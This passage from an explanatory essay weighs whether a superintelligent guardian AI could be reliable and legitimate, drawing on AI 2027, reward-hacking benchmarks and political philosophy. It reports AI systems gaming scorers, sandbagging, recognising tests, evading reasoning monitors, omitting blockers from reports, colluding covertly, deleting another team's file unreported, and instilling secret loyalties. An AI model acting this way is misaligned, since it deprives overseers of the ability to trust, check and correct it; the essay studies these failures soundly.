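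A defender could reply that the guardian's first intervention could be an inspection instead of a raid. Suppose the inspector clears 99 per cent of the harmless projects and mistakenly clears 0.1 per cent of the dangerous ones (two more invented figures). The guardian would then close only about 10 harmless projects a year, but it would miss a catastrophe about every fifty years instead of every hundred. That might still be worthwhile if there is time for an inspection. There probably is when a laboratory is still designing a virus, but not when an AI is already copying itself. Tegmark's protector god couldn't send inspectors without revealing itself, so a thousand research teams a year would see their work fail for no apparent reason.

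Outsiders would find it hard to judge the guardian by its record. They would see about 1,010 stopped projects and no catastrophes, but a guardian that stopped projects for its own reasons could produce the same record. Someone who had taken control of the guardian could also pass off an attack on a competitor's laboratory as an honest mistake.

OpenBrain has a small version of this problem in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 is plotting against the company, whose researchers have probes that react when it seems to be thinking about deception or taking over the world. But the probes also go off by mistake, and for all the company knows, every alarm so far has been false.

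### How a guardian could change

*AI 2027* gives a more detailed account of how an AI's good character could erode. Training initially succeeds in giving Agent-3, the model before Agent-4, the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Further training then rewards results on long, difficult tasks, which erodes that character. The model's idea of honesty narrows until convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying. It also learns to gather resources and flatter people, at first because this helps it to be a better assistant. Working through that reason every time takes effort, so the model eventually does both out of habit. The AI Futures Project calls this account its best-guess speculation.

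Something similar could happen to a guardian that keeps learning on the job. If its training rewards it for every threat it stops, it might come to value stopping threats more than the people it is meant to protect. There is some evidence that faults spread within a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to develop more serious kinds of misalignment.

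Goertzel's Nanny avoids most of these problems by hardly changing, and Consensus-1 avoids most of them by running on chips that accept no other AI. Both designs assume that a guardian can keep up with changing threats while staying the same.

People could also exploit an AI's ability to change itself to take control of it. Suppose an AI's written principles tell it to obey the company's chief executive. The executive could order it to make the next generation of AIs secretly loyal to him, and those AIs could pass the loyalty on to their successors. The AI Futures Project thinks this order probably wouldn't be illegal, so an AI trained to obey the law might still carry it out.

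In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tells its AIs not to help with any unapproved attempt to change the goals of future AIs, but the Oversight Committee could approve a disloyal successor if all its members wanted one. A secret loyalty is hard to hide in a model that reasons in readable English, though people can no longer read the reasoning of Safer-3.

The project also suggests training military AIs to sit out a constitutional crisis when the law is unclear. This seems sensible for an army of drones, since a coup would then need human soldiers. It suits a guardian less well, because if the guardian stops work whenever people dispute who is in charge, anyone planning a catastrophe has a reason to start a dispute first.

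### Checking a system cleverer than its checkers

In April 2028, OpenBrain's safety team has to decide whether to trust Safer-4, which is much cleverer than anyone on the team. The tests suggest that the team's methods would catch an AI working against its makers, and the safety case seems to hold up. But AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case. Almost half a million AIs are doing research at 40 times human speed, while other AIs tutor the technical staff at their screens. If Safer-4 is misaligned, the team will find out too late. Some team members beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind and OpenBrain carries on.

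People can sometimes check the reasoning of a cleverer mind. Many can follow a mathematical proof that they could never have found, and a simple computer program can check a proof too long for anyone to read. This works because a proof ends in an exact statement, but nobody has stated exactly what it means for a guardian to be safe. The checkers therefore have to judge whether the safety case covers the right dangers, as well as whether each step is correct.

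Some checks don't require the checker to be as clever as the system. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. The noise should make the copies worse at everything, but they get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been using some of its intelligence to do those tasks badly. The test is ingenious, and something like it might work in reality. But it catches Agent-4 only because Agent-4 is an imperfect schemer, and OpenBrain's leaders still consider the evidence circumstantial.

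Ordinary tests do worse in the story. Agent-3 sets traps in which Agent-4 could misbehave and apparently get away with it, but the traps are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well.

People could also ask AIs to do the checking, as OpenBrain does. Real AIs are already good at some of the research involved. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

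This is good news for any plan in which AIs help to align their successors, since it suggests they could fix known faults quickly. But people already knew how to measure these failures, so the agents could see whether a method was working. The faults most likely to ruin a guardian are ones nobody has thought of measuring. The models were also small, and unlike Agent-4, they presumably weren't clever enough to resist the treatment.

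AIs are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had labelled. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

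With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. The human figure shows that experts often disagree too, and the proposal they prefer isn't always the one that would work. AIs might also be better at finding a mistake in a finished safety case than at choosing between proposals. Still, the newer models were generally more capable and did no better on this test, so it would be risky to assume that an AI clever enough to be a guardian will also be a good judge of guardians.

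### What tests of today's models show

Nobody can test a guardian yet, but researchers measure how often current models cheat. They call it reward hacking when an AI fools whatever is scoring its work instead of doing the job properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a reward hacking test of 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

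According to Faisal, the scenarios come from 11 environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs. The rate was 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rates, at 50.9 and 62.8 per cent respectively. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, for example, but its true rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

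The huge spread suggests that a developer's training choices matter a great deal, which should encourage anyone hoping to build a guardian with good goals. But a guardian would have far more power than an agent that tidies up files, and if it intervened 1,000 times a year and cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases, it would still cheat eight times a year.

Tests of this size also can't establish the kind of reliability a guardian needs. As a rule of thumb, a system that completes a number of runs without failing probably has a failure rate below three divided by that number. Testers would need about 3,000 perfect runs to be fairly sure that a guardian fails less than once in 1,000 runs, and about 3 million for less than once in a million. Even then, they would only know how it behaved in situations like those tested.

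Models can improve quickly on a particular problem. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a figure of 0 per cent for the newer model. But OpenAI has since added a warning to the model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

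A guardian that behaves honestly on easy tasks may cheat on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code. Some models hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests this is because training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

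A guardian would often work beyond that point. For instance, it might have to search for a hidden copy of a rogue AI, with no way to be certain that it had looked everywhere. It could easily cheat by reporting that there was nothing to find, and anyone else would find that report hard to check. Thaman also found that simple changes to the test environment removed almost 88 per cent of the cheating without making the models worse at their tasks. A company that controls the environment can use such changes, but a guardian would work in the outside world, where people can't close every loophole in advance.

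Greater intelligence may not make a guardian more reliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. According to CyberScoop, the institute's researchers found no link between how capable a model was and how much it cheated, and they blame training methods instead. Fewer than half the models called the cheating wrong when a user challenged them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes mention in their reasoning that they were told not to cheat, and then cheat anyway. A model can therefore know a rule without following it, so testing a guardian's knowledge of its principles would prove very little about whether it would act on them.

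### Models that notice the test

The newest models are harder to assess. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

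An omission like this could matter more in a guardian than in an office assistant. A guardian might report that a country had no rogue AI without adding that it had been unable to search some of the data centres. The report would be accurate but incomplete, and people would feel safe without good reason. Written instructions helped a lot, which is encouraging, but they can only cover omissions that somebody has already noticed.

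OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI had already found that the previous model could evade such monitors, mostly when researchers told it to try, although that model broke safety rules less often than its predecessor.

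A model that knows it is being tested may behave just as well when it isn't. But a test is informative only if a bad guardian is less likely to pass it than a good one. If a bad guardian can tell when people are testing it, both kinds will pass, and further passes will add no information. Agent-4 gets through its tests this way in *AI 2027*. The evidence about real models is much milder, but it is still worrying because a guardian would presumably be better than any current model at noticing a test.

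For now, people can catch AI misbehaviour through monitoring. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases from tests and real use, includes 25 in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. These findings support plans to study AIs of roughly human ability for years before trusting one with more power. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence that is in charge of its own monitors, as Agent-4 nearly was when it ran OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

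### Three guardians with one blind spot

If people can't be sure of one guardian, they might build several and hope that each would catch what the others missed. How much this helps depends on whether the guardians make the same mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three guardians each miss 1 per cent of rogue systems. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one rogue system in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001).

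If the three share a blind spot covering 0.5 per cent of cases, at least one rogue system in 200 gets past all of them. This is 5,000 times worse, even though each guardian is as accurate as before. A single guardian would miss one in 100, so the other two only halve the danger. Adding a hundred more with the same blind spot would hardly reduce it further, but adding one with a different design that caught half of the cases in the blind spot would halve it again.

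Guardians could share a blind spot because they learned from the same data or their makers copied one another's methods. They can also fail together on purpose, as the conspiring Minds do in *Excession*. They can pick up faults from each other after they are built, too.

Current AI agents readily copy a teammate's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

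The effect also outlasted the original task. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

This is a problem for the net of AI police that Turchin and colleagues describe, because AIs that watch one another closely will see a lot of bad examples. Vaid's agents, however, were teammates trying to get work accepted. Guardians whose job was to catch one another might treat cheating as evidence of wrongdoing instead of a useful idea. The 2 per cent figure suggests that keeping guardians apart would work well. But guardians can't stop one another if they can't see one another's work, so their designers would have to choose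 how much of each danger to accept.

Agents have also cooperated when they were supposed to be separate. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. They were working on the same kind of test for the same company, so guardians with different makers and goals might have less reason to help one another. But these agents conspired even though nobody had designed them to.

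Guardians that don't copy each other or conspire can still leave the work to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from agents sharing responsibility, which led them to check less and to ignore problems or pass them on more often. Each of the three guardians in the example might then miss more than the 1 per cent it would miss alone.

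Group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help the teams, which is discouraging for a society of guardians that depends on peer pressure, as the Culture does. Naming one agent as safety lead and having a coordinator publish a safety specification did help. Both are easy to do in a software team, but a lead among guardians would have more influence than the rest, which would make it the obvious first target for anyone who wanted to capture the whole group.

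## Whether a guardian's authority can be legitimate

Even a guardian that never made a mistake would need a right to act, including one that stopped only catastrophes and worked in secret.

A university laboratory is altering a flu virus so that a vaccine will be ready if a similar strain ever arises naturally. The staff are careful and mean well, but the guardian correctly foresees that the finished strain will escape and kill 200 million people. One night it overrides a freezer's thermostat and the samples spoil. The staff assume it was bad luck. The technician who last checked the freezer gets a written warning, and the project loses its funding.

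Almost everybody would be glad that the guardian stopped the virus from escaping, but it may not have been entitled to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three senses of political authority. A ruler may be justified in giving orders and enforcing them, it may be able to create duties to do as it says, or it may have a full right to rule, which means that people also owe it their obedience. The guardian gave the laboratory staff no orders to obey, so at most it was justified in using force.

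### Better reasons to obey

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's, and answers that authority is a service. A ruler has authority over people if they would better follow the reasons they already have by obeying than by deciding for themselves. For example, people already have a reason to pay a fair share towards common needs, and a tax system helps them do so by setting the amount.

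Raz adds the condition that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man called Alf, who should choose his own friends even if government psychologists could choose better ones for him.

A guardian against catastrophes meets both conditions about as easily as any ruler could. Virologists already have an overwhelming reason not to kill 200 million people, and it is hardly important for people to decide for themselves whether to start a pandemic. The protector god does much worse on the second condition, because trying to make people happy would soon lead it to make personal decisions for them, such as choosing Alf's friends.

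Raz's argument also limits a guardian's authority to people who would do better by obeying, and to the subjects where that is true. A guardian could therefore have authority over dangerous viruses but none over schools or marriages, however much it knew about them.

Other philosophers argue that some goals, such as rescuing people from violence and disorder, are so urgent that a state may use force to achieve them without everyone's consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "morally mandatory ends". If everyone had to consent, a few stubborn people could block measures that keep everyone safe. Human survival is surely urgent enough to qualify. But the force also has to be necessary, so this argument would not justify a guardian wherever ordinary inspectors could do the job.

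The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to Raz with the example of a financial adviser. A client might do better by following all the adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand it. One reply is that people are free not to pursue money, so the advice binds them only if they want to be richer. This reply works well for a guardian against catastrophes, because nobody is free to start a pandemic. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues more broadly that Raz's test doesn't capture what makes a democracy legitimate. People may owe some respect to the result of a fair vote even when an expert would have chosen better.

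A. John Simmons, who thinks that authority requires consent, imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour and then governs the people there well. Most readers feel that the annexation is still wrong. Those who think urgent ends can justify authority can attribute this reaction to the injustice and violence of real annexations, but defenders of a perfect guardian can't, because their guardian would take over without either. If its takeover still seems wrong, legitimate authority must require more than good government.

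Raz's argument does not support the guardian in the laboratory, because he also requires that people be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, quotes him as saying that belief in an authority is otherwise "haphazard". A hidden guardian fails this requirement however good it is. Placani thinks open authorities have trouble meeting it too. If people would do better by obeying, they have a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but that is not a reason to believe that it is. People might sensibly obey even an open guardian for safety's sake and still doubt its right to rule.

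### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks a ruler can wrong people without ever treating them badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* illustrates this view with slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans, in the old sense Pettit uses, say these slaves are unfree because their master could interfere whenever he liked. They call being subject to such power domination, even if the power is never used. They reject the idea that freedom means only that nobody interferes, because it implies that these slaves are fairly free and that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at humouring his master, which republicans find absurd.

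*Republicanism* (2003), which Pettit himself wrote as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, says that even if the American colonists' master was kind, "the subjects of a kindly master were subjects still". The colonists may have paid only a penny in tax, but the government in London could also have taken their last penny.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts both removing someone's option and misrepresenting it as interference. The guardian therefore interfered with the laboratory staff twice, by spoiling the samples and by letting them believe it was an accident. Pettit also holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns years later that they were dominated learns that they were less free than they thought. The guardian would dominate even people who have never heard of it and with whom it never interferes.

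Pettit contrasts this with Niko Kolodny's view that the main objection is to being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes it, this kind of inferiority exists only between human beings, and only if they are aware of it. A hidden machine couldn't make anyone inferior in this sense, which is a point in favour of hiding. But Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may also be objectionable, and his main objection would fully apply if people knew that a few humans controlled the machine.

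Not all power over others is domination. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only with 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her the key, but he does so on her instructions and has to answer to her. A guardian could hold its power in the same way if people set the terms and could call it to account.

### What defenders can say about domination

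The worry about domination can also support having a guardian. Without one, anybody able to make a plague has power over everyone else, and republicans have long wanted a state strong enough to protect people from one another. One reliable master might be better than a thousand unreliable ones. Republicans would answer that an unrestrained protector can become a worse danger than the ones it guards against, and that people should limit a master's power instead of hoping for a kinder master.

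A second reply is that domination may be everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) discusses a professor whose students could drive him out of the classroom if they all acted together. If the mere possibility counts as domination, everyone is always dominated, and there is little point in complaining about it. Republicans answer that the students aren't organised, and that none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. This answer doesn't excuse the guardian, which can act alone.

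The best reply is probably that a guardian may be unable to do what its goals rule out. A kind master could become cruel, but a guardian with permanently fixed goals could not, so it may have no power to interfere at will. Republican theorists disagree about whether this would be enough. Some think power stops being arbitrary when effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. Others think the people affected must control it themselves. Consensus-1 might satisfy the first group if its real treaty were public, but not the second, since it isn't corrigible.

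Defenders could also admit that a guardian dominates people and argue that the domination is worth it. Parents have much unchecked power over their children, and few people want to abolish families. But the law has reduced that power by giving children rights, and family life has remained intact. This comparison, which suits Goertzel's Nanny particularly well, supports giving a guardian only as much unchecked power as its task requires.

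### Plans that work only in secret

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle has to stay secret for the action to succeed. For example, a ruler who means to break treaties whenever it suits him can't announce this, because nobody would sign a treaty with him. A hidden guardian can hardly pass this test. The protector god has to stay secret because people who knew about it would stop feeling in control of their lives.

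The political philosopher John Rawls required more than openness. As Rost (2026) summarises his view in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and rulers must justify their use of power with reasons that citizens can follow. The guardian in the laboratory fails the second condition because it gives no reasons.

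Defenders can reply that a policy may be public even if particular actions under it are secret. Everyone knows that the police use undercover officers, and voters can end the practice, but the police don't publish the officers' names. People could likewise know that a guardian sometimes spoils experiments without knowing which ones. Some secrecy might even be necessary, because if the guardian explained exactly why the flu strain would spread so well, it could be telling others how to make one. That risk is a good reason to withhold the details of the virus, but it doesn't justify letting a technician take the blame for the freezer.

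Kant recognized that his publicity test can show that a plan is unjust but not that it is just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. Colossus, for example, told the world that it was taking over. Secrecy therefore counts heavily against a guardian's legitimacy, but openness is only weak evidence for it.

### Rulers far cleverer than the ruled

Tony Rost asks how well a superintelligent authority could meet the usual standards for powerful institutions if it came into the open and tried. He imagines a modest one with a limited task, such as monitoring threats to human survival, while existing governments keep all their other powers. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and it needs their renewed approval at regular intervals. Rost assumes it is at least trying to do its job, so his case is close to an open version of the guardian in the laboratory.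 He judges it by six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What Rost finds |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Defensible grounds for its power | Fails if its reasoning is beyond human understanding; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It explains itself and faces consequences | In doubt; depends partly on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved; may depend on technical progress |
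| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Fails while it is far more capable than they are; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Its powers tend to spread; better institutions might prevent this |
| Institutional resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Everything depends on one system; using several might help |

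The test is strict because failing any one of the six conditions means failing overall, and Rost admits that no existing institution of this kind meets all six perfectly.

He thinks the failures occur because theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Central bank staff, for example, know more about money than most politicians do, but legislators with their own economists can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. If the bank explains itself badly, the other checks still work. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the same human ability to judge what it is doing, so the checks tend to fail together.

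Rost distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its maker kept its workings secret. Disclosing them would have solved that problem, but disclosure wouldn't help with a mind whose reasoning no human can follow.

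One way round this is to judge a ruler by its results, as Raz's view allows. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy, but he warns that a superintelligence may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and that it could influence the measures people use to judge it. A guardian against catastrophes is particularly hard to judge this way, because people can't observe the catastrophes it prevents.

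The prospect of superintelligence also weakens an older argument against rule by experts. The political scientist Robert Dahl opposed what he called guardianship, rule by a class of people who know best, partly because no group had ever shown that it had the necessary knowledge. A superintelligence might have that knowledge, and opponents would then have to rely on other arguments, such as David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone authority over them.

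Rost's standards come from democratic and republican thought, so a ruler defined as far beyond human understanding was always likely to fail them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions; central banks, for example, largely meet the standard for accountability. That shows the framework can distinguish between institutions, but the two failures he considers deepest still follow almost directly from how he defines the ruler.

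A guardian with a narrow task might avoid part of the problem. Ordinary virologists might be able to confirm a danger that only a superhuman mind would have noticed, just as people can check a proof they could never have found. Rost similarly suggests that such a system may have to stick to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

### Back to the laboratory

Spoiling the experiment fails nearly all these tests. The staff would have done better to obey the guardian, but it gave them no order, and they couldn't question or correct it because they had no way of knowing it existed. The university's safety committee might have stopped the work if warned, so the guardian also took over a job that a lower level could have done. And because people don't know that the world depends on a guardian, they haven't prepared for it to break down.

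Four changes would each remove some of the objections.

| Change | Objections it removes | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced in advance | Deception, secrecy, and having no way to know about the guardian | People still can't control it, and may not understand its reasons |
| Appealable | Having no way to contest a decision | The panel may be unable to judge the case |
| Approved by vote | Lack of consent from those who voted yes; secrecy about the general policy | It still deceives the staff, and those who voted no never agreed |
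| Open to exit | Being kept under the guardian by force | Those who stay have no more control than before |

The easiest change is for the guardian to announce itself. If it published a list of what it would stop and wrote to the laboratory, the staff could drop the project early and nobody would blame the technician. The guardian would lose only its disguise, which something so powerful hardly needs. The right of appeal is also useless without an announcement, because staff who blame a thermostat don't know there is a decision to appeal.

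If the guardian is always right about danger, every appeal that overturns one of its judgements lets a catastrophe go ahead. Suppose the guardian stops 10 projects a year, every laboratory appeals, and the panel wrongly sides with the laboratory once in 100 cases. There would be a catastrophe about every ten years. A panel that couldn't overrule the guardian would avoid this, but it could do little more than hear complaints. It might be better to let the panel decide whether the guardian had kept to its list, whether it could have used a gentler method, and what it owed the laboratory. For example, the panel could then clear the technician without releasing the virus.

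A vote would make the guardian more like Bob with his key, but only if people could change their minds, just as Andrea can have her key back after 24 hours. A single vote for a permanent guardian would be like Andrea giving her key away for good, on behalf of her grandchildren as well. Regular votes would help, though voters would have to rely on the guardian for most of what they knew about the dangers.

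Exit is the hardest to provide. David Hume compared people who stay in the country where they were born to a man carried onto a ship without his agreement. The man can leave only by jumping into the sea, so staying on board doesn't show that he consents to the captain's authority. A guardian of the whole Earth leaves people even fewer places to go. If it let a laboratory opt out, a virus made there could still kill people everywhere, and if it kept watching the laboratory, opting out would mean very little. The narrow guardian that does best on Raz's test is therefore the one people are least able to leave. A guardian with broader aims could at least let them opt out of its help with other matters.

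Even with all four changes, the appeals panel and the voters could bind the guardian only as long as it chose to obey them. Andrea could call a locksmith if Bob refused to return the key, but humanity would have nobody to call if the guardian refused to obey. Pettit would presumably still consider the guardian a master, however considerate, while by Raz's argument, people would still have a reason to obey it. Raz's side seems more convincing when the alternative is 200 million deaths, since people who die lose their freedom too, but that reasoning applies to very few of the things a guardian might want to do.

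### The protector god, the Culture and the committee

The protector god does worst by these tests, however kind it is. It has to hide, it aims to do far more than prevent catastrophes, and nobody can vote on it, appeal to it or leave.

The Minds have a fairly good claim to legitimate authority within the Culture. They live openly among its citizens, who can hold referendums and move to another ship or habitat. Raz discusses critics who think that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule, such as shared membership of a community. The Minds are members of the Culture in a way that a machine installed over humanity might not be. But they could still ignore any vote they disliked, so Pettit's objection still applies. The Culture's claim to authority over other societies is much weaker. The Chelgrians had no vote on the plan that led to their civil war, and didn't know the plan existed.

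*AI 2027*'s Oversight Committee is less legitimate than the Culture but easier to reform. Nobody elected it as a body, and the public can't see how it instructs the AI. But its members are human, so voters could understand their reasons, courts could review their decisions, and an election could replace them. None of this needs new political theory. The committee would still face the harder problem that Rost describes in its relationship with its superintelligent AI.

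### Which futures people prefer

There is some evidence about what people want, but little of it concerns guardians. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports answers from the first 14,866 people to take a survey that accompanied *Life 3.0*. The survey asked which of Tegmark's twelve futures they preferred and, separately, who should be in control if superintelligence arrives. Anyone could take part, and people interested in the book were probably much more likely to, so the answers are a poor guide to public opinion.

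In the short descriptions that the survey linked to, Conn also assumes that the benevolent dictator and the protector god succeed, so anyone who chose either was choosing a guardian that works. Their answers are useful for studying legitimacy, but they don't show that the same people would accept the risk of building such a guardian.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) has a better sample, 2,000 adults from across the United States. Three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, with oversight more like that of medicines than industry self-regulation. A majority didn't support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions deserves some caution. The requirement that AI be controllable matters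 here because a perfectly reliable guardian would be safe but might not be controllable.

Approval in a survey wouldn't make a guardian legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority that people accept from authority that is justified, and a ruler can have the first without the second. A guardian that could arrange the world to people's liking would probably be popular whether or not it had any right to rule.
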